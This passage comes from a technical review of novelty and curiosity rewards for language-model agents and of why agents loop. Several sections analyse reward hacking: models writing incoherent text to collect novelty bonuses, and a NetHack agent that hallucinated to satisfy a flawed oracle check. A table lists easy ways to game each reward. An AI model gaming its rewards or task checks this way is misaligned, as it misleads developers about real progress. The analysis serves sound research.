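DORA's filter compares text, so a reworded action can get past it. Suppose "open fridge" has failed because the fridge is locked. The model's next list might include "open the fridge", "open fridge door" and "pull fridge open". The filter keeps all three because none matches a recorded action. They may also score well, because the model had already assigned a high probability to opening the fridge. The agent could then use several exploratory steps on one failed idea.

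Matching commands loosely would make the agent count new actions as repeats. As Gurjar and colleagues point out, "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but lead to different places. Comparing the commands' effects might work better, but the agent would have to try both commands first.

A step counter, clock or changing score in the observation would disable the filter. If the game prints "Turn 41" above the description of the kitchen, the agent never sees the same observation twice. The record for each new observation is empty, so the filter deletes nothing, and DORA just picks among likely actions. The researchers' measurements would also fail, because an agent walking in circles would appear to reach a new state every turn, and its loop count would be zero.

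The prompt in the bandit test begins with a counter of this kind, the number of actions taken so far. If the scaffold treats that text as the observation, the filter never deletes a button. If it ignores the text, the agent runs out of untried buttons after five presses. Either way, the filter can't explain good results over 500 presses, so they must come from the scoring and the schedule for λ.

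The filter can also treat different situations as the same. AlfWorld often returns "Nothing happens". If that message is the whole observation, the agent keeps a single record for all the places where it has seen it, so the filter blocks a command in the bathroom because it failed in the kitchen.

Intelligent Go-Explore is less prone to these problems because it shows the model the list of tried actions. The model can recognise "open the fridge" as a repeat and ignore a turn number, but nothing guarantees that it will, and each judgment requires another call to the model.

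### Measuring novelty in the model's activations

Embeddings are a compromise between exact matching and asking the model. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, add a small learner to an otherwise frozen agent that chooses among software tools. Just before the model names a tool, the learner reads a list of numbers u from its last layer, which summarises the task and what has happened so far. It scores each tool a by

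θₐ·u + α·√(uᵀAₐ⁻¹u).

The first term estimates how useful the tool is in this situation. The second is an exploration bonus. The matrix Aₐ summarises the situations in which the agent has used the tool, and α scales the bonus. If u were always the single number 1, Aₐ would be 1 + N after N uses and the bonus would be α/√(1 + N), almost the same as the count-based bonus from the first section. With real activations, using a tool in one situation also lowers its bonus in similar situations. A turn number or a change of wording should therefore matter less than it does for DORA, provided it has little effect on the activations.

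On four tool-use benchmarks, OLIVIA chose tools more accurately than a fixed ReAct agent and a method that adapts through the prompt. After each choice, OLIVIA is checked against an answer key of the tools the task required, and it learns from the result. Few deployed agents would have such feedback. The fixed agent didn't use it either, so comparing OLIVIA with that agent doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. Yu and colleagues also stop the agent from choosing the same tool more than a set number of times, which prevents endless repetition without any measure of novelty.

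Other researchers apply similar ideas to the text a model writes. In *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026), a small network learns to predict the language model's deeper activations, much as the imitator in RND learns to copy its target. The network's errors are large on passages unlike earlier ones, and the method uses these errors to steer the next word toward ideas the model has not explored. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that exploration guided by a model's internal representations beat random sampling for most combinations of model and task.

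### Outcomes that contradict a written theory

An agent can also look for outcomes that it doesn't expect. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, built a system that writes down its theory of a game and searches for events that the theory predicts badly. In the game, water turns a seed into a plant, one plant makes a baby cow grow up, and two plants do the same for a baby elephant. There is no task. The system has three parts:

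1. The Statistician is a language model that receives the state, the action and a list of written hypotheses. It gives a probability for what happens next.
2. The Scientist is a copy of the same model that proposes revised hypotheses. The system tends to keep a revision if it makes recent events more probable.
3. The Experimenter is a small neural network that plays the game. Reinforcement learning trains it to find events that the Statistician considers improbable.

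The Experimenter's reward is

r_int = −log P(s′ | s, a, H),

where H is the current list of hypotheses. An event with probability 0.9 earns about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 earns 4.6. The language model's weights stay fixed, but another network learns to act, so the model serves only as the judge.

Levy and colleagues compared this reward with learning progress, which they measured as the absolute change in an event's log-probability from one list of hypotheses to the next, so worse predictions also counted as progress. A third reward averaged this progress over six hand-defined kinds of event. In the table, 1 means perfect prediction throughout training and 0 means predictions no better than those made without hypotheses.

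| Experimenter | Moving to an object | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Prediction error | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress, averaged by kind | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Plain learning progress did worse than random actions on everything except moving, because the theory rarely changed. An ordinary predictor improves a little with each training step, but a written theory stays the same until the system accepts a revision. The system accepted about 20% of proposals at first and only about 2% later. In most rounds, every event therefore received zero reward, and the Experimenter drifted back to random behaviour. Averaging by kind of event helped because it carried some reward over from earlier rounds.

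This result reflects the difficulty of measuring progress in a theory that changes in rare jumps, and doesn't show that prediction error is the better reward in general. The game also happened to suit prediction error, because its more advanced events have longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict and so earn more reward. Levy and colleagues don't expect this to hold in more complex environments. The game also seems to contain nothing like a noisy TV.

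The written theory has the same weakness as DORA's record. The model's top three predictions for watering a seed included the correct result 74% of the time when it had hypotheses gathered through prediction error, and never when it had none. The 74% fell to zero when the researchers reworded the game's descriptions. Most of the hypotheses were copies of example sentences from the game.

### Findings that change the model's mind

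*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of information gain called Bayesian surprise to search for scientific findings. The agent receives a dataset but no question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and earns a reward if the result changes the model's belief enough.

To measure belief, the scaffold asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. If the model says yes k times before and k′ times after, the estimated probabilities are

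before: (1 + k)/32 and after: (1 + k + k′)/62.

The reward is 1 if the estimate crosses 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model answers yes 24 times before the test and 3 times after it. The estimate falls from 0.78 to 0.45, so the finding counts as surprising. If the model instead answers yes 9 times after the test, the estimate falls only to 0.55 and the reward is 0, even though most of the model's answers after the test reject the hypothesis.

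The scaffold stores hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the findings above it. To decide which branch to extend, it adds a count-based bonus to the branch's average reward:

average reward + C·√(2·log N(parent)/N),

where N counts visits to the branch, N(parent) counts visits to the branch above it, and C sets the weight on exploration. A branch that has produced few surprises can therefore get another chance.

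Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, this search found 5–29% more surprising results than other search methods. Every method had the same reward, so this comparison tests only the search method. A study with human judges tested the reward itself. People with graduate training in science or engineering found 67% of the results surprising when the reward was Bayesian surprise, which measures how the model's answers changed. When the reward was instead the model's answer to a direct question about each result, they found 11% surprising if the question was whether the result was surprising, 15% if it was whether the result was interesting, and 21% if it was whether the result was useful. But people rated the results of all four searches about equally interesting and useful.

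Agarwal and colleagues later tested whether the scaffold needed a formula to combine the two sets of answers. The model first gave a probability of 0.96 to the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. After they showed it 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its estimate dropped to 0.51, as if the earlier estimate had not counted. The formula gave 0.74. In February 2026 they also replaced the yes-or-no answers with five degrees of belief and the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one, because many informative results fell just short of the threshold.

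The system still does nothing during the search to stop the agent from testing the same hypothesis again in different words. The scaffold measures the model's initial belief in each hypothesis without showing it the results of earlier tests, and the model's weights never change. A claim that was surprising once should therefore count as surprising again when reworded. The researchers use embeddings and a language model to merge duplicates, but only after the search ends.

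Chance findings are also a risk. Among 500 tests on one dataset, some will give false results by chance, and these are more likely than true results to contradict what a well-informed model believes. The reward would then favour these errors, much as a reward for prediction error favours the static on a noisy TV. Human reviewers judged about 98% of a sample of experiments valid and correctly coded, but such experiments can still give false results by chance. Repeating the surprising tests on fresh data would be a better check.

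## What happens when novelty becomes a training reward?

The designs in the last section left the language model's weights unchanged, so what an agent found in one run didn't make it a better explorer in the next. Developers can change that by training the language model itself on a novelty reward, or by training a separate learner to act while the language model judges what is interesting.

### An agent trained on code coverage

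In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (June 2026), Tian, Weng and colleagues trained an agent, JAMEL, to explore web applications such as shops, travel sites and video services. JAMEL's only task is to make each application run code that has not run before. Software engineers call the amount of code that has run "coverage", and normally use it to check how thoroughly their tests exercise a program.

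After each action, the browser reports which parts of the application's code have run. The scaffold adds up four totals,

C(t) = lines + branches + statements + functions,

where each total counts the items that have run at least once since the session began. The reward is

r(t) = 1 if C(t) > C(t − 1), and 0 otherwise.

An agent earns 1 the first time it opens a shopping basket, because doing so runs the basket's code for the first time. Opening it again normally runs the same code and earns 0, even if the page shows a different advertisement. The totals carry over when the browser returns to the start page, so the novelty measure is persistent and the agent can't earn more by repeating the same route. The reward is the same whether an action runs one new line of code or the code for an entire checkout process.

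To keep finding new code, an agent has to remember what it has tried. A full record of web pages soon runs to tens of thousands of tokens, so JAMEL compresses its history:

1. A frozen model with 2 billion parameters reads each past page together with the action the agent took there. The scaffold keeps one list of 2,048 numbers from its last layer.
2. A small trained layer converts each list into the format that the policy model uses for its input tokens.
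3. The policy model, which has 7 billion parameters, reads one converted list per past step, then the current page, and writes the next action.

Forty steps of history take up the space of 40 tokens. People can't read the lists that store this history, so they can't write down what a correct list would contain, which makes the lists hard to train. Tian and colleagues instead use novelty as the training signal, because an agent that keeps reaching new code must have a memory that records what it has already used.

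JAMEL was trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the reward was used only to select examples. A general-purpose language model first explored 86 applications with its full history in the prompt. From each episode, the researchers kept every step up to the last one that earned a reward, and they discarded episodes that earned none. This gave them 24,000 examples, which they used to train JAMEL to write the same action as the original explorer. If an episode earned rewards at steps 3 and 20, JAMEL learned from all 20 steps, including the 18 that found nothing new and earned no reward. Some of those 18 were probably needed to reach step 20, and others may have been wasted.

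The researchers then tested JAMEL on 10 applications it had not seen, with 50 steps on each.

| Agent | Steps that ran new code (of 50) | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with screenshots | 20.9 | 46,521 |
| JAMEL | 20.7 | 2,122 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text only | 19.9 | 37,878 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 8.4 | 5,960 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3.5 (8B) | 5.9 | 5,864 |

JAMEL explored about as well as Gemini while using roughly a twentieth of the input, since Gemini had its full history in the prompt. JAMEL also did better than the other two open-weight agents, which Tian and colleagues suggest stalled because they discard parts of their history. Differences in training may also explain that lead, because developers built those two agents to carry out instructions, while JAMEL had trained on exploring applications from the same collection as the test set. The study also lacks a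 version of JAMEL trained on unfiltered examples, so its results could come from selecting for novelty or simply from imitating a capable explorer.

JAMEL made steady progress on Expedia, Temu and Vipshop. On Taobao and Alibaba, its reward rose in jumps as it reached new parts of each application. On the video service Youku and the fitness application Keep, every agent's reward levelled off early, probably because there was little more to find. JAMEL stalled for long stretches on Pinduoduo, a crowded Chinese shopping application, where pop-up windows covered the page and the agent kept clicking on unresponsive items behind them. Tian and colleagues suspect that dense pages strain the compressed memory. Memory may not be the main cause, though, since the agent could have recognised a pop-up from the current page alone.

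### Bonuses for unusual text

Other researchers add novelty bonuses when they train language models to answer questions or solve problems. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, explain how this differs from exploring an application or a game. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and adding that token gives the next state. Nothing outside the model responds until a checker or a rater scores the finished answer, so a bonus for each new state can only reward novelty in the model's own writing.

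Developers want novelty bonuses because training tends to make a model's answers more alike. A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers according to a network that predicts human preferences. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus to this method and calls the result CD-RLHF. A small predictor, modelled on ICM, uses the text so far and the next token to predict an internal representation of the extended text. The bonus grows with the predictor's error. The model receives it only for the tokens that were not its first choice, about 20% of the total.

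The variety score measures how rarely word sequences recur across ten answers to the same prompt. On a summarising task, a version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters scored 0.40 before RLHF, 0.21 after it, and 0.28 after RLHF with the bonus, so the bonus restored some of the lost variety. It also slightly raised the preference network's quality score, from 0.90 to 0.95. A larger Gemma model gained much less variety on the same task, rising from 0.12 to 0.14. When every token was eligible for the bonus, the smaller model's variety stayed about the same but its quality score fell to 0.88.

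Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a model on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. CDE stands for "Curiosity-Driven Exploration". They first tried counting how often each kind of reasoning had come up, by sorting the embeddings of the model's answers into cells. Most answers fell into the same few cells, so the counts hardly distinguished them. They turned instead to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model that wrote it. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

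B = −(1/T)·Σ log p(token),

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. An answer made of tokens with probability 0.9 has a bonus of about 0.11, and one made of tokens with probability 0.5 has a bonus of 0.69. The total reward is

r + ω·min(|r|/κ, α·B),

where r is the reward for correctness, κ limits the size of the bonus relative to r, α scales it, and ω shrinks during training.

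On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.6% with this bonus and 48.2% with the same training and no bonus. The gain depended on the schedule for ω. A constant bonus gave no gain (48.2%), a gradual decline gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on its shape, and a strong early bonus that ended abruptly gave 50.6%. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that gradually disappeared without it.

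Dai and colleagues also trained several estimators to predict, from a partial answer, whether the finished one would be correct, and gave the model a bonus where the estimators disagreed. Under a different training algorithm, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 estimators. This bonus is more closely tied to the task than perplexity is, because the estimators learn from the checker's results.

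### Why token-level bonuses favoured length

In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) adapted RND, which measures how well a trained network imitates a frozen random one. They first gave a bonus for every token, treating each partial answer as a separate state. They report that this severely damaged performance but give no accuracy figure for this version.

They trace part of the damage to the uneven lengths of answers. In their example, the model writes five answers to one question, with 253, 416, 515, 549 and 701 tokens. Each token ends one partial answer, which makes 2,434 in total. More than half of these are no longer than 253 tokens, because all five answers include partial answers of those lengths. Only 6% are longer than 549 tokens, and they all come from one answer. The imitating network is therefore trained mostly on short texts and makes larger errors on long ones,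 whatever they contain. As a result, the bonus favours longer answers. Processing every partial answer also takes a lot of computation.

CD-RLHF also adds a token-level bonus but does not collapse this way. Its summaries are probably much shorter than worked solutions, and most of its tokens receive no bonus.

Gao and colleagues' method, IMAGINE, makes three changes. It scores each complete answer once. It gives the bonus only to wrong answers, where the checker's reward offers the least guidance. It also adds the bonus after the training algorithm has compared the answers to a question, so it never penalizes a correct answer for being ordinary. The bonus is at most 0.5, and by their formula this maximum falls to 0.07 after 250 training steps.

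On a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.4%, with a margin of error of about 5 points on each figure. On easier school mathematics it rose from 80.8% to 82.5%. The reported 22% improvement on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, means 11 correct answers instead of 9.

IMAGINE's answers still grew longer than those from ordinary training. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign of more complex reasoning. But they note that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and only wrong answers earn the bonus, so the extra length may come partly from the bonus.

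### How incoherent text can earn a bonus

A model can raise any of these text-novelty bonuses by writing nonsense. With CDE, this starts when the model, which samples each token from its own probabilities, happens to pick an unlikely one. That token also makes the text after it harder to predict. If the answer earns a larger bonus, training makes similar choices more common, and the model spreads its probability over more tokens. If it spread it evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, B would reach 11.5, far more than a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

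The table shows worked examples of the reward formula, with r = 1 for a correct answer, r = −1 for a wrong one, κ = 3, and α = ω = 1.

| Answer | Typical token probability | B | Reward with no limit on the bonus | Reward with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct and unusual | 0.6 | 0.51 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and familiar | 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
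| Wrong and incoherent | 0.001 | 6.91 | 5.91 | −0.67 |

With no limit, the incoherent answer gets a reward several times that of a correct one. With the limit, its reward is lower than that of either correct answer but still higher than that of a sensible wrong answer. This matters on hard problems, where all of the model's attempts may be wrong and an incoherent one would get a higher reward than the sensible ones. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem and divides by the spread of their rewards, so even a small difference can have a large effect. Shrinking ω to zero eventually removes this incentive.

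IMAGINE and CD-RLHF are both vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem. Their predictors make large errors on text unlike anything they have trained on, and a model can keep earning the novelty bonus by producing such text endlessly. IMAGINE gives the bonus only to wrong answers, where nonsense is most likely to appear. In CD-RLHF, the preference network and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourage such text.

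Dai and colleagues warn about this kind of gaming but don't show a case of it. The closest evidence is indirect. Their constant bonus left the model's token probabilities unsettled throughout training and did not improve accuracy, and Sun and colleagues found that quality fell when every token could earn a bonus. Neither result shows that the models started writing nonsense.

### Rewarding exploration through later success

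A model can also learn to explore without any novelty bonus. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B with a method called LaMer, which gives the model up to three attempts at the same task from the same starting point. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and it can read this during the next attempt. The return for an action is

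return in this attempt + γ·(return in the next attempt) + γ²·(return in the one after),

where γ is 0.6 by default.

Suppose the model fails its first attempt at Minesweeper but learns where a mine is, then clears the same board on its second attempt for a reward of 1. Ordinary training gives the first attempt no reward, while LaMer gives it 0.6. If success comes on the third attempt instead, the first gets 0.36. LaMer rewards gathering information only if it leads to success later.

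The table compares LaMer with the best conventional reinforcement learning method in the study. Both methods trained on the same number of attempts.

| Task | Conventional: solved in 1 attempt | Conventional: in 3 | LaMer: in 1 | LaMer: in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

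On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected of an agent that spends its first attempt exploring. But the figures don't separate the effect of finding information from the effect of using it. Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so LaMer's 12-point lead there must come mostly from trying other plans and learning from mistakes. The written reflections clearly matter. When the model's memory held only the record of earlier attempts, Sokoban success fell to 34.8%, and when it held only the reflections, success was 56.4%.

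LaMer's attempts varied more than the conventionally trained model's but less than the untrained model's. Variety alone was of little use, since the untrained model solved under 13% of Sokoban and Minesweeper puzzles in three attempts. On two kinds of household chore left out of its training, LaMer succeeded 81% and 50% of the time, compared with 58% and 36% for the conventionally trained model.

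In LaMer, each attempt depends on the previous one, so the attempts can't run in parallel and training takes about twice as long. The model also has to succeed at least occasionally within three attempts. If it never does, LaMer gives it no more to learn from than ordinary training on a task with a sparse reward.

### A language model as judge

ELLM, which Yuqing Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early system in which a language model with fixed weights supplied the reward for training a separate agent. The language model reads a description of the agent's situation and suggests goals, such as chopping down a tree. The scaffold then compares the embedding of each goal with the embedding of a caption describing what the agent did, and rewards the agent if the two are close.

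Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, say ELLM helped agents cover more tasks in Crafter, a survival game. ELLM's main drawback is that it must call the language model for every observation, which is impractical for an agent that learns from billions of them.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, avoided this by collecting the language model's judgements in advance. They used *NetHack*, a dungeon game that displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Their method has three stages:

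1. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, reads pairs of messages from recorded games and says which it prefers, or that it has no preference.
2. A small network learns to give each message a score s that reproduces these preferences. The probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)).
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent plays the game and earns s/N^k for each message whose score is above a threshold. N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and k sets how fast repetition lowers the reward.

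The score s is the language model's rating of how promising an event is, and only the division by N measures novelty. Opening a door, for example, earns a reward before the agent has seen what is behind it.

An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down the stairs because reaching new levels and collecting gold raised its score quickly, so it met dangerous monsters before it was strong enough to fight them. The Motif agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Combining both rewards raised the score further. In two harder tasks, which rewarded agents only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task reward alone or with RND never succeeded, while Motif made progress. On the easiest such task, reaching the second level, RND eventually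 did better than Motif.

Motif still depended partly on the score. The standard prompt for Llama 2 listed maximising the score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper as good play. Without these hints, the agent did worse but still performed well. The recorded games also came from agents trained on the score for a billion steps, so the messages covered situations that a beginner would rarely reach.

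### The hallucinated oracle

Klissarov and colleagues' hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The agent received 50 points for reaching the oracle and nothing otherwise. When trained on this reward combined with Motif's own, it succeeded about 30% of the time. Nobody had previously made progress on the task without human demonstrations. But when the researchers watched the agent play, they saw that it almost never left the first level.

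The agent waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which makes a character in the game hallucinate and see monsters as other creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking, even if the monster attacked first, until the monster looked like the oracle. The software checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so it marked the task as complete.

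The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone can produce unwanted behaviour when combined. Their explanation is that Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and those skills let it exploit a flaw in the task. An agent trained only on the oracle reward never found this exploit.

That last comparison is weak evidence that the oracle reward was harmless by itself. The agent trained on it failed to learn the task, so it had little chance to discover a trick. The flaw was in the software's check from the beginning, and another sufficiently skilled agent might have found it too. The combination still matters in practice, since a reward can look safe in testing only because the agent is too weak to exploit it.

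When the researchers reworded the prompt for Llama 2 without changing its meaning much, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. Small changes in the language model's preferences had led to completely different behaviour after training. The researchers also tested a version of the task in which success didn't count if the agent was hallucinating. Motif still did well, though its success rate was lower.

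### Judging during play, and judging images

Motif needs recorded games, which is a problem when there is no good player to record. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes this need with a system called ONI. While the agent plays *NetHack*, a language model on a separate machine labels the messages the agent encounters, without pausing the game. Over 2 billion steps, the model labels only about 810,000 of the messages.

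The study compared three ways of turning labels into rewards. The simplest stores each message with its label, "helpful" or "unhelpful", and gives a reward of 1 when a helpful message comes up again. The second trains a small network to predict the label, so it also works on messages the language model hasn't seen. The third learns from comparisons between messages, as Motif does. The version with predicted labels matched Motif on every task except the oracle task, without Motif's extra billion steps of recorded play. When trained with no task reward, it also did better than Motif on three of four measures of progress. This partly answers the objection that Motif succeeded because of the game score.

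Simply storing the labels worked nearly as well, because messages repeat so often early in the game. That version got much worse when the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, but the version with predicted labels did not.

Zheng and colleagues also built a version of ELLM that needs less computation and compares goals and messages by the words they contain. It came close to Motif and ONI on the main tasks, but failed completely without a term that lowered the reward for repeated messages. This method therefore needed to count messages as well as judge their relevance. Agents told to "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold" behaved almost identically, because the two goals use nearly the same words. ONI's language model was able to distinguish the two goals.

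SENSEI applies the same idea to images, for environments that print no messages. GPT-4 compares pairs of images and says which is more interesting, and a network learns to predict its preferences. The agent combines that prediction with a measure of uncertainty:

r = interest + β·disagreement,

where disagreement is how much several predictors differ about what will happen next. β is small while the agent is somewhere uninteresting and larger once the interest score passes a moving threshold. A robot arm might therefore head for a drawer because drawers look interesting, and then try unfamiliar movements once it gets there. Sancaktar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot desk and small dungeon games. The reward peaked at events such as opening a drawer or picking up a key, and they report that the agent interacted with more of its surroundings during free exploration.

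### The world's response and the model's own output

These methods differ in whether a reward depends on something outside the learner.

| Method | What the reward measures | Who or what produces it | An easy way to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMEL | whether an action ran new code | the application | trigger many minor functions |
| CD-RLHF, IMAGINE | how unfamiliar a text is to a predictor | the model being trained | write incoherent text |
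| CDE (perplexity) | how improbable a text is to its writer | the model being trained | write incoherent text |
| LaMer | success now or in later attempts | the task | exploit a flaw in how the task checks success |
| Motif, ONI, SENSEI | how promising an event looks to a judge | the environment, then the judge | cause events that only look promising |

If JAMEL typed random letters into a search box, the first search might run new code, but further random searches would mostly run the same code and earn no reward. An application has a limited amount of code, so the reward eventually runs out, whereas a model can always write another improbable sentence. The agent could still exploit a coverage reward. If a form used a different function to reject each kind of invalid entry, the agent would be rewarded for making every mistake once.

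A judge's reward is in between, because the agent can't write *NetHack*'s messages and has to act to make them appear, but the judge may reward a message that reflects no achievement. When Klissarov and colleagues asked for agents that go deeper into the dungeon, two of the messages with the highest rewards were "In what direction?" and "You can see again." The game prints the first when a player starts a command that needs a direction, before anything has happened. It prints the second when blindness ends, so an agent would have to go blind to earn that reward. Dividing a message's reward by its number of repetitions limits how much an agent can collect this way.

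Rewards that depend on the world also have more requirements. JAMEL needs access to the application's code, Motif and ONI need a game with captions, and LaMer needs a task it can restart from the same point. A perplexity bonus uses only probabilities the model already computes, so developers can add it to almost any training run.

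## Why do language-model agents repeat themselves, and does seeking novelty stop it?

A loop is a repeated action or cycle of states that yields no progress and no new information. Seeking novelty can reduce looping, because an agent that prefers new options is less likely to repeat itself. DORA's filter, for example, cut one model's repeated actions in text games by about 70%. How well novelty-seeking works depends on what the agent repeats, why it does so and how much it remembers.

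### Kinds of loop and how to detect them

In the simplest kind of loop, an agent repeats the same command, such as a click on a button that doesn't respond. Comparing commands is enough to detect this. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, count a repetition when an agent calls the same tool with identical arguments on three or more turns in a row.

An agent can also go round a cycle of states without ever giving the same command twice in a row, for instance by walking back and forth between two rooms. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents from records of their runs, defines a cycle as leaving a state and coming back to it. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A single return may be sensible, because the agent might come back to try another route. *TIDE* therefore counts a cycle as a loop only if it exactly repeats the cycle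 just before it. The loop ratio is

actions spent in repeated cycles / all actions.

Suppose an agent goes from the hall to the kitchen and back three times, then goes upstairs and finishes. It has taken seven actions. Only the second and third round trips count toward the loop ratio, which is therefore 4/7, or 57%.

The hardest kind of repetition to detect is the same plan in different words. Seah and colleagues compare an agent's written reasoning on consecutive turns using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They call the reasoning stagnant when the similarity is above 75%. In one run, the agent announced in identical words on two consecutive turns that it was giving up. The measure catches copies like this but misses rewording. "I will try to open the locked door" and "Let me attempt to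 unlock the door" share three of twelve distinct words, so they score 25%.

Other researchers use looser definitions, some of which count any return to an earlier state, so loop rates from different studies aren't comparable.

### How often agents loop

*TIDE* reports loop ratios for 17 models, none newer than 2025, on five sets of text tasks. The table gives some of these ratios. The Qwen3 versions in the table answer without long written reasoning.

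| Model | Stacking blocks | Crossing a frozen lake | Sudoku | Household chores | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 63.3% | 15.7% | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.8% | 32.0% | 22.5% | 0.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.0% | 37.7% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

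Larger models mostly looped less, though Qwen3 30B looped more than Qwen3 4B on the frozen lake. The strongest models hardly looped at all on these tasks, but agents that operate a computer through its screen looped much more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.4% of actions were part of loops on one set of desktop tasks and 21.6% on a set of Windows tasks. For GPT-4o, paired with a smaller model that chose where to click, the figure was 36.8% on the first set.

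*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a game in which the player follows links from one Wikipedia page to reach another. The agent gets 30 steps, and each prompt lists the pages it has already visited. The paper counts any second visit to a page as a loop. On the easy version, Gemini 3 looped in 13% of games and still won 62% of those. On the hard version, where the shortest route takes seven or eight links, it looped in 86% of games and won 10% of those, but it won every game in which it didn't loop.

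Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games and won about 12% of the games in which it looped. The study's main text gives that win rate as 1%, but that can't be right, because the model won 18% of all hard games and only 8% were free of loops.

Loops may be less harmful than these figures suggest, because a lost game always runs for the full 30 steps, which leaves far more chances to revisit a page than a quick win does. Some revisits are also reasonable attempts to find a better link, but many clearly aren't. In one game, Gemini 3, looking for a village in India, spent most of steps 8 to 30 going back and forth between the pages for a town and its district.

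Seah and colleagues report on a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two openly released models, called Model E and Model F, on cybersecurity puzzles. Model E repeated an action at least three times in a row in 28.9% of runs, and Model F in 12.4%. The gap in stagnant reasoning was much wider, at 55.3% for Model E and 3.6% for Model F. When Model F got stuck, it often gave up instead.

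### Why loops start

One explanation is that a model prefers an easy wrong action to a hard right one. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, show how ordinary training can produce this preference. Suppose the right step is hard to tell apart from other plausible ones, so that the model sees n candidates, while an easy step such as going back to the start is always available. In the training examples, the right step follows with probability 1 − p and the easy step with probability p. A model that can't distinguish the candidates does best in training by dividing the probability of the right step among them:

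easy step: p; each candidate: (1 − p)/n.

At p = 0.3, the right step appears in the training examples more than twice as often as the easy step, going back. But with five candidates for the right step, each gets a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.3 for going back. A model that always takes its most probable action will go back to the start, face the same choice and go back again.

Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a puzzle with five paths leading from a junction and a goal at the end of one. When the model always took its most probable action, it reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. When they shortened the paths, the right one became easier to learn and the model almost stopped looping.

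Full-sized models show a similar pattern in their written reasoning. On competition mathematics at temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating text in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the larger model whose answers it had been trained to imitate. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. These results fit the explanation, but they concern loops in text, and an agent acting in an environment might loop for other reasons.

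Pipis and colleagues found another cause of repetition in a version of the puzzle with no hard step. The training examples chose among the five paths at random, so the model should have given each a probability of 0.2. It learned slightly uneven probabilities instead, and the same paths tended to remain more probable each time it returned to the junction. When the model always took the most probable path, it repeated the one it chose most often about 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of trials. An agent that keeps making the same mistake after starting over may have this problem.

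### Why loops last

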